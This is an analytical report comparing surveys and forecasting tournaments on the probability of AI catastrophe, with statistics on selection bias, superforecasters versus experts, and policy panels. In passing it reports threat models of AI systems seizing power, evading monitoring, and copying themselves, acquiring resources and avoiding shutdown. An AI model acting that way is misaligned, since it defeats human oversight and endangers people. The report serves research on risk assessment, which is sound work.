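The earlier *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* focused on how a catastrophe might happen. In August 2020, researchers asked 135 people working on AI safety and governance which scenarios were most likely, and 75 (56%) replied. Members of a small community who know one another are much easier to persuade to respond than a list of 18,459 strangers. The high response rate reduces the problem of missing replies, but the organisers chose the 135 names themselves, so the results say little about researchers outside that community.

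Two polls asked this community for a single number. In May 2021 a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, sent two questions to about 117 people. Most worked at organisations concerned with long-term AI risk, including OpenAI, DeepMind and the foundation Open Philanthropy. Of those contacted, 44 (38%) replied.

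Both questions concerned the possibility that "the overall value of the future" would be drastically lower than it could have been. The median estimate was 20% for this happening because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them intended. This outcome includes much more than extinction. One respondent noted that a future far better than the present would qualify if it could have been drastically better still. The answers ranged from 2% to 98%, varying about as widely as those of machine-learning researchers.

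In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk polled its attendees on the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to publication gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question did not mention AI, so the estimates cover all causes, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. Not all the attendees were alignment researchers. One attendee put the probability of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, adding that disempowerment would not necessarily make the future bad. The 25% median is therefore not an estimate by alignment researchers of the probability of extinction from AI.

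In the summit poll, 43 of the 59 respondents said the community should put more resources into the danger that people would use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI systems seizing power for themselves, though those who expected human-level AI soonest leaned the other way. These answers may reflect how much money each problem already receives. Even so, a reference model that included only AI systems seizing power would leave out a danger that this community takes very seriously.

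### What each group has heard of

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed both machine-learning and alignment researchers. P(doom) is informal shorthand for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the others included about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship, ERA:AI, which also funded the study and hosted Field while he carried it out.

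Field reports that 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, which would be about ten of the 111. But the published percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 respondents, which would make the safety group eight people. Their average scores on the survey's nine statements of belief are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered that part. A group this small cannot represent alignment researchers as a whole.

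The results for everyone else are based on more respondents. Field asked people how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table shows the percentage who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it, for all four safety concepts and the two less familiar ones from machine learning.

| Concept | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
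| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying in operation | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
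| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random field | A network showing which uncertain quantities depend directly on one another | 41% | 44% |

According to the abstract of Field's paper, only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the body of the paper shows that 21% is the share who knew the concept fairly well or well. Another 16% must have known a little about it, since the other 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. More than 37% had therefore heard of the concept, because some of the 63% recognised the name. Citing the abstract's figure would understate how familiar machine-learning researchers were with the concept.

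Researchers can agree with an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. Specialists in a large field often don't know the vocabulary of its other branches, and two in five respondents had little or no familiarity with Markov random fields, which are part of machine learning.

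### Selection and ignorance

Alignment researchers have studied catastrophe most closely, but critics in machine learning say these researchers entered the field because they were already worried. Machine-learning researchers are a broader group, but alignment researchers say that many of them have never learned the arguments they reject.

It is hard to see how the objection about worry could be wrong altogether, since few people would devote a career to preventing something they thought almost impossible. The answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey show how much this could matter. Suppose that studying alignment changes nobody's mind, and that a researcher's chance of moving into the field is proportional to his or her estimate of the risk. Someone who answers 20% is then twice as likely to move as someone who answers 10%. The average estimate among the people who move will be

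(mean² + standard deviation²) / mean.

For the general question, the mean was 16.2% and the standard deviation 23 percentage points, which gives about 49%. This is higher than the 34% average at the 2026 summit and the averages of roughly 30% and 40% in the 2021 poll. The questions differ, and the assumption is crude because people also choose jobs for the salary or because a problem interests them. Still, selection alone could produce estimates as high as those seen among alignment researchers, even if they had learned nothing about the probability from their studies.

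These researchers would give the same estimates if they had looked closely and found the danger to be real. By Goldman's test, their average is therefore weak evidence about the probability. Their causal claims are more useful, because an outsider can check an explanation of how a system might evade monitoring without knowing why its author took up the subject. A panel of alignment researchers can therefore contribute more to a model's causal links than to its final probability estimate.

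Machine-learning researchers are also self-selected. Anyone who thought that building advanced AI would probably kill everyone would have a strong reason not to build it. Some who came to that view may have moved into alignment, which would lower the average risk estimate among those who stayed. None of these surveys measures how many people left the field or never entered it, so the AI Impacts sample represents, at best, people who chose to do AI research.

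The complaint about ignorance has some support. In Field's survey, people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of the risk than others did. Neither result shows whether knowledge or worry came first, since worried people have more reason to read about the danger.

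Field also ran a more direct test of the question. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, a good explanation of the arguments should have had a larger effect. But the test was weak, because only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or around 22 for each reading, and each reading took under five minutes.

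Before asking researchers for their views, an AI Impacts survey presented the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system gives people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Most did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Many researchers who had never worked on alignment therefore accepted that the problem exists, and disagreed mainly about how urgent it is.

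The researchers who had barely considered the subject gave a median estimate of 5%, which is the best evidence that worried people did not distort the AI Impacts result. But their lack of prior thought makes them less expert as well as less biased. Some could not remember ever thinking about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so their answers are little more than guesses made during a survey.

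These researchers may still be confident about other people's errors. In the 2023 survey, 55% said people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Someone who based the expert model on these opinions would treat much public worry as a mistake before any interviews took place. Yet the median respondent in the same survey gave the worst outcome a 5% chance. A model-builder should therefore ask these experts about AI systems, not about what the public gets wrong.

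### Financial and career interests

People who work for AI companies have an obvious interest in the answer, but it could bias them in either direction. An employee with shares in the company may want to believe its products are safe, or may fear that talk of extinction will bring regulation. Talk of extreme danger can also make a product sound more powerful than a competitor's. In 2023, AI Impacts analyzed industry and academic respondents separately and found a median of at least 5% in both groups. So company staff as a whole don't dismiss the danger, though this doesn't show whether they rate it lower than academics do. The industry group also includes both people who build the most advanced systems and people at firms that only use AI.

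The worried researchers and the companies also overlap. Some of the largest companies employ alignment researchers, who may benefit both when their employer succeeds and when the public takes their problem seriously. One attendee at the 2026 summit complained that most AI safety fellowships serve as internship programmes for the laboratories. A junior researcher on that path may hesitate to say that a likely future employer should stop its work. Researchers at non-profit organisations avoid this pressure but still depend on their donors.

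In 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the warning should be taken seriously partly because many of the signatories are independent of industry. Their independence counters the suspicion that companies are advertising their own power, but it does not show that the signatories reached their views separately. A signature also provides no probability or mechanism that a model-builder could use.

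The people who run the surveys also have interests. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, funded the AI Impacts research. The organisers of the 2020 scenario survey counted AI Impacts among the leading AI safety and governance organisations. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please donors because it has found funding easy to obtain, and that much of the money went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. In 2022 it also sent invitations under different affiliations and logos and saw no systematic difference in response rates, although this was not a careful experiment.

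The data are public, so a sceptic can reanalyse them as Kauk did. Field's survey has more of the weaknesses of an ordinary expert panel, since he recruited many of the safety researchers from his own fellowship. A team that assembles its own panel will probably also start with people it knows, but it can at least ask each expert about their employers, shareholdings and funders, and when they first became concerned about AI, and publish the answers with the model.

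## Superforecasters and the 2022 forecasting tournament

Machine-learning and alignment researchers are both self-selected, but superforecasters come from outside AI. They earned their reputations by forecasting political and economic questions, and their standing doesn't depend on whether AI turns out to be dangerous. A researcher who distrusts the specialists' motives may therefore prefer to ask superforecasters. The fullest record of their views on AI catastrophe comes from a 2022 tournament in which they worked alongside specialists.

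### Why choose a proven forecaster

Superforecasting grew out of tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored to learn how to get accurate probabilities for geopolitical events. The winning team, which Philip Tetlock helped to lead, put its best performers into elite groups each year. They stayed accurate for two years running, on hundreds of questions and a wide range of topics, even though some had probably been lucky and their scores should have fallen back towards the average.

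Anyone can check a superforecaster's record by counting how many of their 70% predictions came true. Neither group of AI specialists has such a record. A machine-learning researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 5% may never have had to tell 5% from 1% before, and has no score to show whether they can.

But the superforecasters' record covers questions that closed within about two years, and the evidence that they beat specialists is weaker than commonly believed. The best-known comparison was with intelligence analysts. It used a purpose-built algorithm to combine the superforecasters' answers, but took the analysts' answers from a thinly traded prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as the probability. When generalists also used a prediction market, the two groups did about equally well. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found it unclear whether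 generalists outperform specialists in the specialists' field, and criticized the shortage of data.

### How the organisers ran the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which later produced the conditional trees, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether skilled short-range forecasters tend to hold particular views about the long run. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) summarises the results.

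The tournament's full report lists 80 experts among the 169 participants, which leaves 89 superforecasters. There were 32 experts on AI, 15 on general long-run risks, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate. Some of the institute's later posts reverse the two totals, but the report's breakdown by field adds up to 80 experts.

The organisers recruited experts by contacting organisations working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. In a survey of participants, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

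The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that each included both groups. In the last, each team read another team's written reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts until the end of October.

It is difficult to reward accurate forecasts of extinction, because no one would be alive to be paid. Even for survivable disasters, the outcome may come decades too late. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe ordinary forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to a subject with such slow feedback. The organisers of the 2022 tournament paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030.

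Under reciprocal scoring, participants give their own forecasts and predict those of other participants. Someone who thinks extinction has a 0.1% chance might predict that the experts' median will be 2%. If it turns out to be 3%, that person scores better than someone who predicted 20%. The organisers hoped that people who understand others' reasoning well would also judge the question well. There is some evidence of this for short-range questions, but none yet for forecasts to 2100.

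Participants who did well at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of every risk, which seems to favour the sceptics. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their higher scores may come from knowing their colleagues' views, which would not help them judge the risk from AI.

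### What the two groups predicted

Catastrophe was defined as above, and extinction again meant a fall in the world population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts. The experts are AI specialists in the first four rows and experts from all the fields in the last two.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
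| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% | 2 |

People often confuse the tournament's median forecasts for extinction caused by AI with those for extinction from any cause. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, did this in a podcast interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, when he gave 6% and 1%, the medians for extinction from any cause, as the AI figures.

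The eightfold gap on AI for 2100 is similar to the gap on nuclear war. Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, and superforecasters put it at 0.074%, a ratio of about seven. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. At least part of the disagreement about AI therefore seems to come from a general difference in how dangerous people think the world is, which more technical knowledge about AI would not remove.

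The two groups mostly agreed on questions where history offered a guide. In *The Extinction Tournament*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander (2023) points to their similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about unprecedented events, such as a worldwide nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise would predict this, since neither group had ever received feedback on such events.

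Some of the gap came from different views of how soon very capable AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and that of the 20 or so AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered this survey.) Under the same assumption, the experts' estimate was still six times as high.

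### Disagreement inside each group

Individual superforecasters differed much more than the median suggests. Among the 88 who estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Others answered exactly zero, either because they thought extinction impossible or because they rounded down. On the question about 2030, one superforecaster's first estimate was 21.9%, while the median was 0.0001%.

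The estimates of the 29 AI experts who answered the question about 2100 were closer together but still far apart. Most ranged from 0.1% to near certainty, and two were orders of magnitude lower. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% falls well inside that range, and many individual experts were therefore closer to the typical superforecaster than to their most worried colleagues.

This spread matters most to a team that can recruit only a small panel. Suppose, as a simplification, that the logarithms of superforecasters' estimates follow a bell curve and that about two-thirds of the estimates lie within a factor of 100 of the median. The medians of two randomly drawn seven-person panels would then differ by more than sevenfold about half the time. That is nearly as large as the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament. Researchers comparing panels this small could therefore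 mistake chance variation for a difference between professions.

The medians of the full groups are much steadier. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around the superforecasters' median was about twice the lower end. This interval shows how precisely the tournament estimated the median, not how sure any forecaster was or how much they agreed. Someone who names superforecasters as the source of an expert model has therefore chosen how to recruit people and combine their forecasts, but still has to decide what to do about members who reject the median.

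The written arguments that each team had to summarise are more useful than the median forecasts for drawing the boxes and arrows of a reference model. Those who doubted that AI would cause extinction made a mainly practical case. One team observed that two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted peoples, who don't depend on anyone else, number about ten thousand, twice as many people as would need to survive to avoid extinction under the tournament's definition. Another argued that an AI system would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Several expected armies to fight back while the system was still trying to gain control of mines and factories.

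Participants with higher estimates replied that engineered pathogens or self-replicating machines, for example, could kill people without anyone having to find them one by one. Some feared that armed forces would trust AI too much in nuclear planning. Teams also disagreed over whether people would hand critical systems to AI because it was more efficient, and whether regulation would work.

All of this could go into an influence diagram, but not under the heading "superforecasters". Mixed teams wrote the final summaries and presented arguments on both sides without attributing each one to a kind of participant. The tournament therefore provides separate forecasts for each group but largely shared reasons.

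### Were these the right experts?

Critics say the organisers recruited experts who were already worried. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The share of AI researchers in general who have attended such a meetup is certainly far smaller. Many effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

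Others complain that the experts didn't know enough. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. Alexander wondered whether some of the "AI experts" made robot arms and had never come across the arguments about extinction. Including specialists in unrelated kinds of AI would probably lower the median or just add noise, whereas recruiting from a worried community should raise it.

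Dropouts may have changed the sample further. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts left, against 19% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters are used to spending months on such a contest, but for experts it was an unusual and badly paid way to spend a summer. The reader suggested that experts willing to stay to the end may also be more open to strange possibilities, including extinction. Nobody tested this, but it is a reason to doubt that the remaining experts resembled those who left.

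The background material may have influenced the answers too. Participants saw seven earlier estimates of the danger from AI, four of which were exactly 5%, and people who are unsure of a number often stay close to one they have just read. Asking for odds instead of percentages, with examples of very unlikely events, lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk by several orders of magnitude. Experts who already held a view were probably less suggestible.

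The 5% median from the AI Impacts surveys is the best evidence that the tournament's expert sample was not wildly unusual. The surveys' question covered more than extinction, so the tournament experts' 3% seems roughly in line with their 5%. The samples may share some faults, but the tournament's median doesn't seem to depend on effective altruists alone.

Critics have also questioned the superforecasters. McCluskey found that many of them thought recent AI progress was more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments. One was mystified by how an AI system could ever understand causality, and changed his mind a little after McCluskey recommended some reading. Some participants complained online about careless forecasts, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

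Not all good forecasters share the superforecasters' low estimates. In September 2022 Samotsvety, a group of 13 forecasters with a strong record, put the chance of AI systems taking over by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. A takeover needn't kill anyone, so the figure is not comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, but that difference seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, Alexander found that the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, after the tournament closed. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023 and found that most of them stood by their forecasts.

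Few people changed their minds during the tournament, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. McCluskey blamed the format, which spread discussion over 59 questions and required each participant to work on at least 15. Other participants said they hardly got to know their teammates and had waited more than a week for a reply to a comment, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Better conditions might have brought the groups closer together, and the institute tested this the following spring.

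### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the organisers found through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

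The organisers picked the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them does not measure how far apart superforecasters and AI experts are as a whole. At the start, the concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics', while in the tournament the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The sceptics' median of 0.10% was also lower than the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in the tournament, even though the new question counted "unrecoverable collapse" as well as extinction. Collapse meant that the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

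Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to new attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

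Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations and found moderate evidence against one of them, poor engagement. The participants could summarise the other side's case well, both during the project and in later surveys. No one knows whether 1,000 hours would have achieved what 80 did not, but Karger told Rodriguez that he saw no sign that it would.

The researchers had hoped for a second explanation, that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Then a few years of waiting would show who was right. They looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100. For each crux C, a participant's estimate of the catastrophe U has to satisfy

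P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

In one of the report's examples, a concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. So the participant thinks there is an 80% chance that the answer will move the estimate by less than five percentage points. A question about 2030 that is likely to have the expected answer usually won't change an estimate much, even for someone who takes the question seriously.

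One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the pair of participants the researchers used as typical, knowing the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their estimates by 5%, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such a finding.

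These conditional forecasts date from the spring of 2023, weeks after GPT-4 appeared. A positive finding would settle the question without waiting for 2030. Anyone who wants to use the camps' figures today should therefore first look for an evaluator's report that meets the study's criteria, because the sceptics said that one such report would raise their estimate about tenfold.

The groups also had different cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research and whether it was succeeding, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Evidence that persuaded one group would often not persuade the other. Near-term economic effects, which get much of the public attention, weren't strong cruxes for either group.

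Different expectations about the long run explained more of the disagreement, though the groups' long-run views were closer than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

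Rosenberg and colleagues name four points on which the groups differed:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing every human will remain difficult for an advanced system
- how well society will respond

All four fit the six-box diagram described earlier, corresponding to capability gains, misaligned goals, scale of harm and institutional response. The two camps could therefore accept most of the same boxes while disagreeing about the strength of the arrows and how long each step would take. A single diagram might represent both camps if it left out the probabilities.

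The fourth explanation, a difference in worldview, limits that hope. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. The sceptics also tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, however plausible each step was. An influence diagram of AI catastrophe is such an argument, so some superforecasters might correct every box in it and still think it has little bearing on what will happen.

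People who gave low estimates of the risk could still take it seriously. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity call for the same response from policymakers. In the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among different risks.

### The 2025 check on accuracy

By mid-2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a count that appears to include each date and sub-question separately. The 38 questions concerned AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports how the groups did.

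Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But both groups expected slower progress on AI than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of AI systems and in a mathematics contest for school students.

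| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

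The four results favour the experts, but they are not independent tests, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them. If they count as only one piece of evidence, the odds that the experts had the better picture of near-term progress are roughly 3 to 1. Treating them as independent and multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' would give about 65 to 1. Goldman's point about agreement among experts who share a source also applies here.

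On the climate questions, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their greater accuracy on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about their own fields.

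Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions asked about rare events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. For the box in an expert model that covers AI capability over the next few years, a chart of past progress may work as well as a panel from either group.

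Most importantly for the choice of source, accuracy didn't correlate with any particular view of the long-run danger. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the earlier argument from reciprocal scoring, because the people best at predicting others' opinions gave lower estimates but the people best at predicting events did not.

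Short-range skill may still be relevant despite the correlation of zero. With 38 questions, few of them about AI, a participant's score depends heavily on luck, which would hide a weak relationship. Many participants were also good forecasters to begin with, which leaves less variation to explain. But because the correlation is zero, this accuracy check can't be used to support either 0.38% or 3%.

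### Whom to believe about 2100

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who designed the tournament, discuss why participants did not change their views in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They argue that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result can embarrass them for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

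The second finding suggests that some worried experts spent most of their time with people who agreed with them, which should lower confidence in their estimates. The first is more ambiguous. Wishful or fearful thinking could lead someone to forecast little trouble by 2024 and a great deal by 2100, but so could a consistent theory that AI becomes dangerous only once it far exceeds human ability. The accuracy check can't distinguish these explanations, because both lead to the same predictions for the years it covers.

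Survival to 2100 would also do little to show which group was right. The group that said 0.38% would have given survival a 99.62% chance and the group that said 3% a 97% chance, so survival would favour the first group by odds of only 1.03 to 1. A hundred separate tests would be informative, since about three events should occur if 3% is right, but there is only one human species to observe.

Superforecasters' records don't show how well they forecast very unlikely events, because those records come mainly from events that are neither very likely nor very unlikely. Karger said in an interview that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very low probabilities, and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low.

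The strongest argument for using superforecasters as a source is that they draw on a wider range of experience than AI research alone, including the past wars and pandemics that bear on the scale of harm. The sample is also less tilted towards people with a prior interest in existential risk. These are good reasons to consult them on the later boxes of the diagram, but not to prefer their final number, because they did no better than specialists across the 38 questions and did worse on the four about AI.

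The case against relying on superforecasters is strongest on the question of how an AI catastrophe could happen, which they mostly have to learn from specialists. Many suspected that rapid progress was hype, and most had done little work on existential risk before the tournament.

More questions close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his writing on superintelligence, will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. In 2030 the institute will be able to check again whether more accurate forecasters hold different views about extinction, this time with forecasts tested over eight years instead of two or three.

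## Policy specialists and mixed expert panels

None of the three groups considered so far specialises in how governments, companies and emergency services would respond once AI began to cause serious harm. Institutional response is the only box in the six-box diagram that policy specialists alone know well. It could change the final estimate a great deal, since officials might order a shutdown soon after a warning or argue about it for a year.

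### What policy specialists know

Policy specialists know who has which powers and at what stage they can use them. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute had just asked a panel when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the directive didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. In an influence diagram, the power to block a release affects deployment, while the power to cut off access affects the harm that follows. Many voters would miss this difference, and a machine-learning researcher might too.

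Specialists with a security background also know about misuse. A chemist can judge whether an AI system's instructions for making a poison are correct, but someone who has studied illicit weapons programmes knows how often the groups running them fail to buy the ingredients or keep the work secret. Other specialists study how institutions cope with many kinds of disaster. RAND, a US policy research organisation, compared the risks from AI with those from nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. It concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

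Most judgments about institutions depend on technical claims that policy specialists have to take from other experts. Suppose a specialist thinks a government would act in time in 80% of cases where safety tests gave a clear warning. If alignment researchers put the chance of a clear warning at 30%, the chance of a warning followed by timely action is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. A specialist who assumed the tests would give a clear warning would say 80%. Technical researchers can make the opposite mistake by assuming that officials would ignore a clear warning.

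Policy specialists also think about what kind of evidence a government may act on. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay co-written by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, argues that governments should not act on forecasts of extinction from AI without evidence for them, because no validated method produced them. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act before seeing their evidence. A democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials must be able to explain the numbers they use.

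The essay concedes that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful, which is the main reason not to ignore the forecasts entirely. Still, its argument favours an expert model that shows how a catastrophe could happen over one that gives only a probability. An official can explain a chain of events to the public and defend each step.

### Few estimates of their own

Policy specialists have published few separate estimates of the danger from AI. The 2020 and 2021 polls included some people who worked on AI governance, but grouped them with alignment researchers. Policy specialists' views are therefore usually available only from mixed panels whose organisers have published a breakdown.

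*Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (University of Queensland, June 2026) describes one such panel, made up of 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the wider community. The university's researchers worked with the research group MIT FutureTech and used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, see their peers' reasoning, and then revise their ratings. The panel rated 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks, over three rounds in late 2025.

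The experts judged that 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But this study counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. A large enough financial crash would qualify even if it killed no one. In the forecasting studies described earlier, a catastrophe must kill more than 800 million people.

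The experts differed widely when asked for their three main concerns. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, while 23.5% chose the centralisation of power and 22.1% chose disinformation. The panel included policy advisers, but the published totals don't show whether they answered differently from the technologists.

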